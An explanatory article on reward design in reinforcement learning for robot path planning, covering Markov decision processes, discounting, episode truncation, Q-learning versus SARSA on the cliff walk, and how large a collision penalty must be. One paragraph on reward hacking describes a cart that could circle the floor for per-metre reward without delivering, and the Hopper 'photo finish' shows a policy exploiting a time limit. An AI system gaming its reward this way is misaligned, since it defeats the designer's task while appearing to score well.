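# Reinforcement learning for robot path planning, and how reward design shapes safety

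## How a robot learns a route from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. In robot path planning, the program steers a machine, such as a cart in a warehouse, an arm over a workbench, or a car in traffic, from one place to another. The designer decides what adds to or subtracts from the score but doesn't specify the route. The training procedure then searches for behaviour with a high total score. The risk the trained robot takes depends on a few numbers in the scoring rule, especially the penalty for time, the penalty for a collision, and how ending a run early affects the score.

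Suppose a cart carries parts across a factory floor to an assembly station. The direct route runs along the edge of an open maintenance pit, where the floor is oily and the cart sometimes slides. A parallel aisle avoids the pit but takes two more moves.

### The cart as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next; here, it is the cart's cell on the floor grid. An *action* is a command available in that state, such as moving one cell forward or one cell left. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, a cart commanded to move forward from the last cell before the station reaches the station with probability 0.95 and slides into the pit with probability 0.05.

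The *reward* $R(s,a,s')$ is the number attached to that transition. Suppose the cart receives +20 for arriving, −50 for falling into the pit, and a further −1 for every move. The −1 is a step cost, which encourages the cart to hurry. The −50 is a collision penalty, a term that covers entering any forbidden state as well as actual impacts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history, so if the cart's speed affects its chance of sliding, the state should include speed too.

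A *policy* is the rule that maps the robot's situation to an action. On a small floor it can be a table with one entry per cell; in most current robots it is a trained neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over a run:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward more the further in the future it is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the aisle route from that last cell (aside, forward, into the station) has a return of $-1 + 0.9(-1) + 0.81(20-1) = 13.49$.

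Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end, but it shrinks distant penalties along with distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 50 for a fall twenty moves away counts as $50 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 6, in the present return. Discounting can also make a robot abandon its goal, as Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) show in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. Their example is a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at cell 5 and a cost of $x+1$ for a move from cell $x$. Without discounting, the trip from cell 0 costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while pushing against the end wall at cell 0 costs 1 per move forever, so its total is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the endless pushing costs only 10 and the trip costs 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay at cell 0. At 0.95 the figures are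 20 and 13.1, and the optimal policy is to go to the goal.

The *value function* $V^*(s)$ gives the best expected return available from each state. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed the underlying method in the 1950s:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the robot lands, averaged over the possible outcomes. For the cell beside the pit, with the neighbouring aisle cell worth 16.1 and nothing to earn after either the station or the pit:

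$$V^* = \max\{\,0.95 \times 19 + 0.05 \times (-51),\; -1 + 0.9 \times 16.1\,\} = \max\{15.5,\ 13.49\} = 15.5$$

The optimal policy for these rewards is to drive along the pit, which saves two moves but leads to a fall one time in twenty. If the penalty rises from 50 to 100 and the floor stays just as slippery, the figure for this route drops to 13.0, so the cart takes the aisle.

### Where a run ends

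Training proceeds in *episodes*, separate runs that each begin with a reset: the cart goes back to the store and tries again. The station and the pit are both *terminal states*. They end the episode, and no reward of either sign follows them, so their value is zero. (The charge of 50 belongs to the move into the pit, not to any time spent there.)

Other runs end only because they reach a time limit. An engineer may stop every episode at 200 moves so that a cart stuck in a corner does not use up the training time. Ending an episode this way, when the task could have continued, is called *truncation*. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface for training environments that reports terminal states and truncations as separate signals, because a learning algorithm has to treat them differently. After a terminal state, the last move's estimated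 value is the reward $r$ alone. After a truncation, it is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the algorithm's current estimate of the final state's value and accounts for the rewards that could have followed.

The difference affects safety. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is terminal, a car loses no reward by crossing it so fast that it would crash a moment later, because the crash falls outside the scored run. If the finish line only truncates the episode, the car's state beyond the line still counts, and training favours a slower and safer last stretch.

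Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) observed both effects in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to travel forward. When the time limit was part of the task and the policy received the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the end of the period, in what they call a "photo finish", and would have fallen had the simulation continued. When they treated the limit as a truncation, a policy trained on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps. Treating the limit as part of the task is correct only if the deadline is real. A cart that works all day has no such deadline, so truncation is the correct treatment. Pardo and colleagues describe confusing the two as a common mistake.

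### Routes without learning

Robots followed planned routes long before they learned routes from rewards. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki, 2023) traces the field to the idea of the configuration space, around 1979. Each point in this space is one complete placement of the robot, which is a position on the floor and perhaps a heading for the cart, or six angles for an arm with six joints.

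One family of planners lays a grid over a map and searches for the shortest chain of free cells from start to goal. Dijkstra's algorithm examines cells in order of path length from the start. A* adds an estimate of each cell's remaining distance to the goal, so it examines promising cells first. The result is optimal only up to the resolution of the grid, as Karaman and Frazzoli (2011) note in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A hundred divisions per axis give 10,000 cells for the cart's position and a trillion for the six-joint arm.

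Sampling planners do not use a grid. A *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT) starts from the robot's current configuration. The planner repeatedly draws a random configuration, finds the nearest node in the tree, and extends a branch from that node towards the random point. It adds the new segment to the tree if the segment is free of collisions and discards it otherwise. It stops when a branch reaches the goal or time runs out. A related method, the probabilistic roadmap, connects random collision-free configurations into a reusable network. Karaman and Frazzoli single out factory floors as a place where this is useful, since the layout stays the same between trips. A roadmap might well be the sensible choice for the cart in the example.

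A planner is *complete* if it always finishes in finite time, returning a valid path if one exists and reporting failure otherwise. Complete planners exist but are too slow for practical use. RRT has a weaker guarantee, *probabilistic completeness*, which means that if a path exists, the chance of missing it falls to zero as the number of samples grows without limit. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that the paths from the basic RRT almost surely do not approach the optimal path, and introduced a variant, RRT*, whose paths do.

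How a planner treats collisions matters most for safety. Orthey and colleagues treat collision avoidance as a constraint, so the planner rejects every state that violates it, however much time the path would save. But this guarantee holds only within the map and motion model that the engineer supplied. The shortest path skims the edge of the pit and still counts as collision-free, so if the model leaves out the oil, the planner will send the cart along that path. Planners can favour configurations with more clearance to allow for such errors, although Orthey and colleagues note that the distance calculations often take a lot of computation.

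### What learning offers and what it gives up

Learning does not require anyone to write down the transition probabilities. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each move it shifts one entry towards what just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,Q(s,a) + \rho\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

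Here $\rho$ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The bracket is the Bellman equation with one observed outcome instead of the average over all possible outcomes, so the oil on the floor affects the table through the falls it causes. To discover better routes, the robot has to try actions that currently look worse, so designers usually make a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its moves random. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for situations that never came up in training.

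After training, the robot no longer has to search for a route, because the network turns each observation into an action. That is attractive when the search space is enormous, as it is for RoboBallet, a learned planner for eight robot arms in one factory cell, or when no map exists. According to *CORE Planner* (2026), search methods in unknown surroundings spend more and more effort maintaining the map as the explored area expands, while sampling planners often need a long time to find any feasible path. That paper proposes a learned alternative, so its criticism of the classical methods is not independent. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) favours a different approach and says deep reinforcement learning has many drawbacks, but it still calls reinforcement learning the most popular paradigm for navigation in commercial applications.

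Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the robot will find a safe route. Q-learning has a convergence theorem, but it assumes that the robot visits every reachable pair of state and action infinitely often, which no training run does. When a neural network replaces the table, even that theorem generally no longer applies. A trained policy may miss a path that exists, or drive into the pit from a corner of the floor that training rarely covered, and the method includes no check that would reveal the fault beforehand.

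Georgiev and colleagues compared Q-learning on small grid mazes with a two-stage method that explored until it had tried every action in every cell, then ran Dijkstra's algorithm on the resulting map. On a representative maze, the two-stage method was about 135 times faster than the quickest version of Q-learning and used about 23 times fewer moves. The comparison somewhat favors planning, because every action in these mazes always had the same result, so one trial of each was enough. On a slippery floor, where the same action can have different results, the robot would need to try each action more than once.

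Georgiev and colleagues also ran a noisy version, in which one command in a hundred went astray. Q-learning's estimates for the maze as a whole then failed to settle on the optimal values, even with 10,000 episodes. The routes were still often good. With one choice of learning rate and exploration, the longest test run took 68 moves, compared with 70 for a planner given the exact probabilities, but with another choice it took 2,596. The researchers could find good settings only by trial and error, which is a concern for anyone who has to vouch for the robot.

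Nguyen, Nahavandi and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning*, see promise in hybrids that combine the adaptability of learning with the predictable behaviour of a classical planner. The designer of a hybrid must still decide which part of the system keeps the robot away from hazards such as pits.

### Three places to put safety

Designers most commonly account for hazards in the reward, by adding a penalty for collisions. Training then balances that penalty against the time saved, as in the calculation for the cart. Georgiev and colleagues would like designers to state such penalties in real units (seconds, energy, money) instead of adjusting them until the robot behaves acceptably. For the cart, that would mean comparing the repair bill and the stoppage with the minutes saved. The right penalty is harder to determine when the robot could hit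 a person.

Even when every penalty is the right size, a robot can earn high reward in a way the designer did not intend. This is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. The learning algorithm works correctly, but the reward it maximises does not match the task. For example, a delivery cart rewarded for every metre it drives could learn to circle the floor without delivering anything.

The rule for ending an episode can also encourage safety. If a fall ends the episode, the cart loses all the reward it could still have earned, even without an explicit penalty. Pardo and colleagues built a small traffic problem in which a car stuck in a slow queue has to reach an exit. Staying in the queue advances the car with probability 0.5 per step. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the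 exit. When the car is one slot from the exit with plenty of time left, waiting will almost certainly succeed and overtaking only adds risk. With a single step left, overtaking gives an 80% chance of the reward, compared with 50% for staying, and a crash loses no future reward because the episode is about to end anyway. Ending the episode therefore deters crashes only to the extent that the car could have earned more reward by continuing. If only step penalties remain, ending early increases the total reward.

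The remaining option is to set a limit outside the policy. A *safety filter* checks each command and changes or blocks any that would break the limit, regardless of the expected return. For the cart, it could be a few lines of code that refuse any move into the cells along the pit. A designer can also keep the limit separate from the reward during training by posing a *constrained problem*, in which the policy must maximise the reward while a separate safety measure, such as falls per thousand trips, stays below a fixed figure. The designer still has to collect that measure, and a filter still needs a correct model of where the pit is and how far the cart can slide. A filter also leaves the learned policy unchanged. If the reward still favours the edge, the cart may drive up to the forbidden cells, repeat the same blocked command, and deliver nothing.

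## Choosing between a short risky route and a long safe one

For the cart beside the pit, raising the collision penalty from 50 to 100 moved the best route into the aisle. Two textbook grid worlds, both small enough to solve exactly, show the same kind of switch. In one, the route switches when only the time penalty changes. In the other, the rewards stay fixed, and the route depends on how the learning algorithm treats its own random moves.

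### A good exit beside a bad one

Russell and Norvig (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a widely used textbook now in its fourth edition, put a robot on a floor four squares wide and three high:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips at a right angle to it with probability 0.1 for each side. If it runs into the wall or the edge of the floor, it stays where it was. A move into an exit earns +1 or −1 and ends the run. Every other move earns a reward $r$, normally −0.04. Rewards are not discounted.

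Because of the slips, a fixed list of moves is a poor plan. "Up, up, right, right, right" leads from the start to the good exit if every move works, which happens with probability $0.8^5 = 0.32768$. A series of slips can also carry the robot round the other side of the wall to the exit, but that raises the total probability only to 0.32776, according to *Making Complex Decisions*, the corresponding chapter of the book's third edition. The robot needs a policy that gives a move for every square it might slip into.

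The choice between a short and a long route arises in square (3,1), column 3 of the bottom row. Going up, the robot is three moves from the good exit but has to pass the bad one. Going left around the wall takes seven moves. Hahsler, in *MDP*, a set of worked code for the textbook, computes the value of every square for $r = -0.04$. With those values, the two actions compare as follows:

$$\text{Up: } -0.04 + 0.8(0.7003) + 0.1(0.6953) + 0.1(0.4279) \approx 0.633$$

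$$\text{Left: } -0.04 + 0.8(0.6953) + 0.1(0.7003) + 0.1(0.6514) \approx 0.651$$

The long way round wins, but only by about 0.02, and a slightly higher charge per move reverses the result. The exact point of reversal is easy to find because the expected return of any fixed policy is a straight line in $r$: the average number of ordinary moves times $r$, plus the chance of the good exit, minus the chance of the bad one. The optimal policy changes where two such lines cross. Solving the Bellman equations for the fourth edition's rewards gives these ranges:

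| Reward $r$ for an ordinary move | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits and never leaves |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk of slipping into the bad exit |
| −0.0448 to −0.0221 | Takes the long way round from (3,1), but accepts some risk in squares next to the bad exit |
| −1.5643 to −0.0448 | Takes the short cut from (3,1) |
| −1.6497 to −1.5643 | Heads for the bad exit from (3,1), but for the good one from (3,2) |
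| Below −1.6497 | Heads for the nearest exit from every square, even if it is the bad one |

Some teaching material uses slightly different figures. The third edition gives −1.6284 as the lowest threshold and −0.4278 to −0.0850 as the range for the short cut. It also attaches rewards to squares instead of moves, but this adds one more $r$ to every completed run, so it doesn't change which route is best. At −0.0850, the robot also starts turning towards the short cut from (2,1), one square further back. The exact values are −1.6497 instead of −1.6284, and −0.4526 instead of −0.4278.

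In the no-risk range, the optimal policy in the corner square (4,1), directly below the bad exit, is to push down against the edge of the floor until a sideways slip carries the robot left. This takes ten moves on average. Commanding "left" would take about 1.1 moves, but with a one-in-nine chance of ending up in the bad exit, which is worth −1, instead of a position worth roughly 0.8. That risk lowers the expected return by about 0.2. Avoiding it takes about nine extra moves, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty per move is less than about 0.022.

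At the other extreme, as $r$ becomes more negative, the robot's best route switches from the good exit to the bad one, one square at a time. From the corner, heading straight for the bad exit becomes optimal when $r$ falls below −0.4526. By $r = -2$, it is also optimal from (3,2), where the bad exit is one move away and the good one is two. Stepping into the bad exit from there has an expected return of about −1.57, compared with −1.90 for going on to the good one, because ending the run stops the step penalties.

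The penalty for the bad exit is −1 throughout. In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a university lecture on the same grid, Gao (2021) observes that the policy becomes more conservative as conditions improve. A designer who raises the step cost, perhaps because the robot is too slow, therefore also makes the robot less careful, even if the collision penalty stays the same. A deadline has the same effect here as it had for the car in the slow queue. With three moves left, a robot in (3,1) can reach the good exit only by going up.

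### The cliff walk

In the grid above, the floor makes the robot slip. In the cliff walk, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use in their textbook on reinforcement learning, the robot always moves as commanded, and the only random moves are the ones it chooses in order to explore.

The grid is twelve squares wide and four high. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. Each move earns −1, except that a move into the cliff earns −100 and returns the robot to the start. The episode ends only when the robot reaches the goal, so after a fall it still has the whole route ahead of it. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. The route one row higher takes 15 moves, and the one along the top row takes 17.

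Two learning algorithms reach different routes from these rewards. Q-learning, as before, shifts each table entry towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

SARSA, which takes its name from the five items in its update (state, action, reward, next state, next action), uses the same rule without the maximum:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,Q(s,a) + \rho\,\bigl[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

In the SARSA update, $a'$ is the action the robot chooses in the next state, even if it chooses at random. Q-learning instead uses the action with the highest estimated value in that state, regardless of which action the robot takes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents both as short programs with the same overall structure. In the cliff walk, only the goal is terminal, so after a fall the target is −100 plus the estimated value of the start state.

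Suppose the robot explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that one move in ten is random and each of the four directions gets a quarter of those. It has just stepped onto an edge square with eight moves still to go. From there, moving forward is worth −8, moving up or back is worth −10, and moving down is worth −113 (the fall plus a fresh 13-move walk). Q-learning gives the step onto that square a target of $-1 - 8 = -9$. With the same estimates, the SARSA target averages

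$$-1 + 0.925(-8) + 0.05(-10) + 0.025(-113) \approx -11.7$$

Stepping onto an edge square therefore looks about 2.7 worse under SARSA, and there are ten such squares in a row. Moving up one row adds only two moves to the trip, so SARSA learns to take that detour, while Q-learning learns to follow the edge.

Q-learning correctly identifies the best route, but the robot earns less reward while learning than it does with SARSA. In Sutton and Barto's published curves, which cover 500 episodes with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Q-learning settles at roughly −50 per episode and SARSA at roughly −25. The chance of making ten moves along the edge without a random step down is $0.975^{10}$, or about 78%, so more than one attempt in five ends in a fall.

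SARSA, an *on-policy* method, estimates the value of the policy the robot is following, including its exploration, while Q-learning, an *off-policy* method, estimates the value of the best policy, regardless of how the robot behaves while collecting experience. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of another AI textbook, recommends on-policy methods where ignoring the robot's actual behaviour could be dangerous, because they can account for the penalties of exploring.

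The difference disappears as exploration fades. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), SARSA with a fixed $\varepsilon$ converges to the value of the exploring policy. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero while the robot still tries every action in every state infinitely often, SARSA converges to the optimal values. On this grid, a robot that no longer explores cannot fall, so the edge becomes the best route and both algorithms learn to take it.

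SARSA's detour is thus a response to the robot's own random moves. This is an advantage for a machine that learns on the factory floor, where every fall during training costs money, but it is a weaker reason to trust the finished policy. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) trained both algorithms with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and found the same split, with Q-learning's route directly above the cliff and SARSA's farther away. It also notes that researchers often train Q-learning with random moves and then switch them off for evaluation. The edge route then earns the full −13, and SARSA's detour only adds moves.

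If a real robot sometimes slips and the training grid leaves this out, the Q-learning route is dangerous, and SARSA's detour helps only because the random moves in training happen to resemble slips. If the training grid includes slips, they affect Q-learning's estimates too, because the maximum in its update removes the effect of the robot's bad choices but not the effect of slips.

Results on modified cliffs do not always favour SARSA. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests versions with low and high uncertainty, and SARSA struggled to find the best path to the goal in both. Q-learning came closer to the paper's risk-averse variant of SARSA, although it reached the goal less often in the early stages.

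The choice between the two updates also matters for robots that learn from recorded data. *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024) uses the cliff to explain why a SARSA-type update can work better in practice than one that takes a maximum. The maximum may select an action that is not in the recordings, and the estimated value of that action can be badly wrong. SARSA uses only next actions that appear in the data. Expected SARSA, a variant, instead averages the estimated values of all possible next actions, weighted by how often the policy would choose each.

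### The break-even penalty for two factory routes

In a factory, a crash usually ends the trip, and its probability depends on the floor and the machine. Suppose the cart has a longer delivery. It receives a reward of 20 for arriving and loses 1 per step, without discounting. The short route takes 6 steps, with a 5% chance of a crash at step 3. The safe route takes 12 steps. A crash ends the episode and adds a penalty of $C$.

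On the short route, 95% of trips earn $20 - 6 = 14$, and the other 5% earn $-3 - C$. The expected returns are

$$V_{\text{short}} = 0.95 \times 14 + 0.05(-3 - C) = 13.15 - 0.05C, \qquad V_{\text{long}} = 20 - 12 = 8$$

The two routes have equal value when the crash penalty is $C = 5.15 / 0.05 = 103$. With any smaller penalty, the optimal policy takes the short route and crashes on one trip in twenty. At a penalty of 50, the short route is worth 10.65 and is still the better choice, although a penalty two and a half times the reward for a delivery may look severe to the person who sets it.

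The same calculation works for any pair of routes like this one. Let $G$ be the goal reward, $c$ the step cost, $p$ the crash probability, $n_s$ and $n_l$ the lengths of the short and long routes, and $k$ the step at which the crash happens. The break-even penalty is

$$C^* = \frac{c\,(n_l - n_s)}{p} - G + c\,(n_s - k)$$

For the cart, the formula gives $120 - 20 + 3 = 103$. The cart saves 6 steps per trip and crashes once in 20 trips, so it saves 120 steps for each crash. The formula subtracts the reward of 20 that the cart misses when it crashes, then adds 3 for the step penalties it avoids by not finishing the trip.

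| Crash probability | Step cost 0.5 | Step cost 1 | Step cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 281.5 | 583 | 1,186 |
| 5% | 41.5 | 103 | 226 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 43 | 106 |

The required penalty rises as crashes become rarer, because the cart saves more time per crash. Doubling the step cost also more than doubles the break-even penalty in every row, because the reward for arriving stays the same. In general, the right penalty depends on more than two routes, but even with two, a designer who changes the step cost has to recalculate the penalty.

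A small increase in the penalty $C$ can also switch the optimal policy from the short route to the long one. At $C = 100$ the optimal policy crashes on 5% of trips, and at $C = 106$ it never crashes. No value of $C$ produces a crash rate of 1%, because neither route has that rate. A designer who wants a particular rate has to state it as a limit, as in a constrained problem.

Near the break-even point, the learning algorithm also needs many trips to determine which route is better. At $C = 100$ the short route is worth 8.15, only 0.15 more than the long one, but each trip along it returns either 14 or −103. These returns have a standard deviation of about 25.5, so it takes roughly 29,000 trips to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.15. At $C = 150$ the gap between the routes is 2.35, and about 240 trips reduce the standard error to the size of the gap. Early in training, the short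 route may look better than it is, because the first 20 trips along it have a 36% chance of including no crash.

Expected return also doesn't measure the spread of outcomes. When $C$ is exactly 103, a certain return of 8 counts the same as a gamble between 14 and −106. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) creates this situation in a cliff walk where reaching the goal earns +1, falling earns −1, and either ends the episode. The robot sometimes moves in a random direction regardless of the command. The researchers tuned that randomness and the discount factor until the risky and safe routes had similar expected returns. They then compared a standard learning method with their own, which takes the whole distribution of returns into account. The two trained policies had similar average returns and could be told apart only by their distributions. A plant manager would probably care which route the robot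 took, but if training maximizes only the average return, a preference for the safe route has to be expressed through a larger $C$.

### What small worlds can and cannot show

A toy world is useful because the right answer is known. The four-by-three grid has nine ordinary squares and four actions, which allows $4^9 = 262{,}144$ fixed policies, few enough for a computer to check every one. Hahsler's program instead applied the Bellman equation repeatedly to every square until the values stopped changing, which took 58 rounds.

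With exact values, an engineer can find faults that ordinary testing would miss. Hahsler wrote a simple policy by hand (go up, then right along the top row) and simulated 1,000 runs from each square. From the start, the policy averaged about 0.70, close to the optimum of 0.745. From the corner under the bad exit, it averaged −0.87 because going up leads straight into that exit, while the optimal policy earns 0.43 from there. Tests run only from the start would have given little sign of the problem, since the robot rarely reaches that corner.

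The robot in these grid worlds always knows which square it occupies. Gao notes that in practice an agent often cannot easily tell what state it is in, and that it is then better to use a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only noisy signals of the state. If a cart's position estimate is off by half a metre, the cart may drive along the pit while its map shows it on the safe route.

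Grid worlds also leave out most of the physics. A grid robot has no momentum and can reverse direction on the next move, while a loaded cart needs room to brake. An engineer can add speed and heading to the state, but ten speeds and eight headings multiply the number of states by 80. For a six-joint arm, a table of exact values is infeasible, so the engineer has to rely on a trained network and a finite number of tests.

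The calculation for the two routes assumed a 5% crash probability, but in a factory this figure is an estimate. If the true probability is 1%, the break-even penalty rises from 103 to 583, so a cart trained with a penalty of 120 will still learn the short route.

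## How large a collision penalty must be

The break-even calculation compared two known routes. A robot that steers freely among scattered obstacles has too many possible paths to list, and nobody knows the crash probability of each one in advance. Its designer needs a penalty large enough to rule out dangerous paths without identifying them beforehand.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments from OpenAI, includes a standard version of this problem called PointGoal1, which *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) uses as a test. A simple robot drives across a flat floor to a goal while avoiding hazards. The policy controls the robot's direction and forward speed, and a simulated lidar measures the distance to nearby objects. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it. Each time the robot reaches the goal, the goal moves somewhere else. An episode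 lasts 1,000 steps. A designer can calculate the penalty before training or let the training procedure adjust it.

### A penalty from the stopping time

A moving robot can be certain to crash before it touches anything. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the example of a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. They call a state *irrecoverable* if the robot has not crashed yet but every possible sequence of actions ends in a crash. They assume the crash follows within $H$ steps. For a robot among hazards, $H$ is roughly the number of steps it needs to stop.

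Suppose that every ordinary reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. After a crash the robot enters an *absorbing* state, which it never leaves and in which it receives $-C$ at every step. The penalty is large enough if every action that makes a crash unavoidable is worth less than every action that keeps the robot safe. To guarantee this, Thomas and colleagues compare the best case for the dangerous action with the worst case for the safe one. At best, the dangerous action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on. At worst, the safe action earns $r_{\min}$ forever. With discounting, a reward of $r$ at every step forever adds up to $r/(1-\gamma)$, so both sides of the comparison share the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels. The requirement is then

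$$r_{\max} - \gamma^{H}\,(r_{\max}+C) < r_{\min}$$

The left side is full reward forever, minus the drop from $r_{\max}$ to $-C$ that begins after $H$ steps. Solving for $C$ gives the bound:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and a crash occurs within 10 steps, the per-step penalty $C$ must exceed $1/0.99^{10} - 1 = 1/0.904 - 1 = 0.106$. Applying this penalty at every step from the crash onward is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$, or 10.6, at the moment of the crash. The robot's possible gain gives the same figure. Ten steps at full reward are worth at most 9.56 after discounting, and a penalty ten steps away is discounted to 90.4% of its size, so it must be at least $9.56/0.904 = 10.6$.

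If the crash can take 100 steps to arrive, the per-step penalty rises to 1.73 and the single penalty to 173. $H$ counts control steps, so it depends on the electronics as well as the brakes. A robot that needs one second to stop has $H = 10$ if it receives ten commands a second and $H = 100$ if it receives a hundred. The discount factor matters too, especially when a crash is slow to arrive:

| Discount factor | Single penalty, crash within 10 steps | Single penalty, crash within 100 steps |
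|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.7 | about 376,000 |
| 0.99 | 10.6 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 105 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away shrinks to less than 0.003% of its original size, so a designer who wants to keep that discount factor must make the penalty enormous to compensate.

The bound also depends on where the rewards lie relative to zero. If they run from −1 to 0, as they do for a robot that is only penalized for each step, the spread is the same but the single penalty for $H = 10$ rises from 10.6 to 110.6. In the worst case, a safe robot never reaches its goal and receives −1 per step forever, for a discounted return of −100, and crashing has to be worse than that. The formula gives a penalty large enough for this case. Most robots do better, so a smaller penalty will often be enough, and it may be much smaller.

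A more serious restriction is that the proof assumes deterministic motion, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. On an oily floor, a risky move causes a crash only some of the time, and in the two-route calculation, the required penalty grew as crashes became rarer. A penalty of 10.6 would do little to stop a robot from taking a 1% risk of crashing to save many steps.

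Thomas and colleagues built a training method on the bound. It trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state, uses them to simulate 10-step runs from states the robot has visited, and recalculates $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards so far. The robot can thus learn from simulated crashes instead of real ones. They tested the method on Hopper and three other simulated bodies (a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid). The standard versions of some of these tasks give a constant bonus for every step the robot stays upright, which the researchers removed because it already rewards safety. Their method achieved competitive rewards with fewer falls than several safety methods that learn without a predictive model.

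The theoretical guarantee does not cover these results. The theory relies on the most pessimistic of the models' predictions, but in practice Thomas and colleagues averaged the predictions because the pessimistic version was too conservative and hampered exploration. They also had to choose $H$ without knowing how long a crash can take. Simulating more steps makes $H$ more likely to be long enough, but the prediction errors accumulate with every step.

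### Why a larger penalty can be harmless

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, some finite penalty is always enough, and any larger one leads to the same optimal behaviour. When those conditions hold, a designer who cannot calculate the bound can choose a very large penalty without distorting the robot's optimal behaviour in other ways.

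Their argument rests on the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. From any state outside it, the robot eventually fails. Once the penalty is large enough that leaving the kernel is never worthwhile, an optimal robot that starts inside it never fails and so never incurs the penalty. Raising the penalty further therefore doesn't change the value of the robot's routes. The optimal policy is then also the best of all policies that never fail, which is what the designer wanted.

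For motion in discrete steps, the penalty for failure has to exceed

$$P^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\text{worst}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the longest that failure can take to occur once it is unavoidable, and $R_U$ is the largest reward available in that time. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the largest reward for a move that ends outside the kernel, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the smallest reward for one that ends inside. $V_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel when the robot follows the best safe policy.

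With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, $T = 10$ and nothing to earn in the worst safe state, the threshold is 12.7. This is slightly higher than the earlier bound of 10.6 because it allows for two more rewarded moves before the failure takes effect. If the robot could always earn a return of at least 5 by safe means, the threshold would drop to 7.2. If it could always earn 11.5, the loss of that future reward would deter it without any penalty. A designer can therefore reduce the penalty needed by making sure the robot can always earn reward safely.

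A designer can seldom compute $P^*$, because that requires knowing the viability kernel, but the formula shows what the threshold depends on. Massiani and colleagues point out that the threshold grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the robot's planning horizon, which the discount factor sets. Raising the discount factor may therefore improve safety more than raising the penalty.

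The proof again assumes deterministic motion, and its conclusion depends on that assumption. In the four-by-three grid, where the robot sometimes slipped, worsening the bad exit relative to the penalty for each step made the best policy slower. A larger collision penalty has no downside in theory if the robot has a risk-free path. If every path carries some risk, raising the penalty makes the robot give up more and more time for smaller and smaller reductions in that risk.

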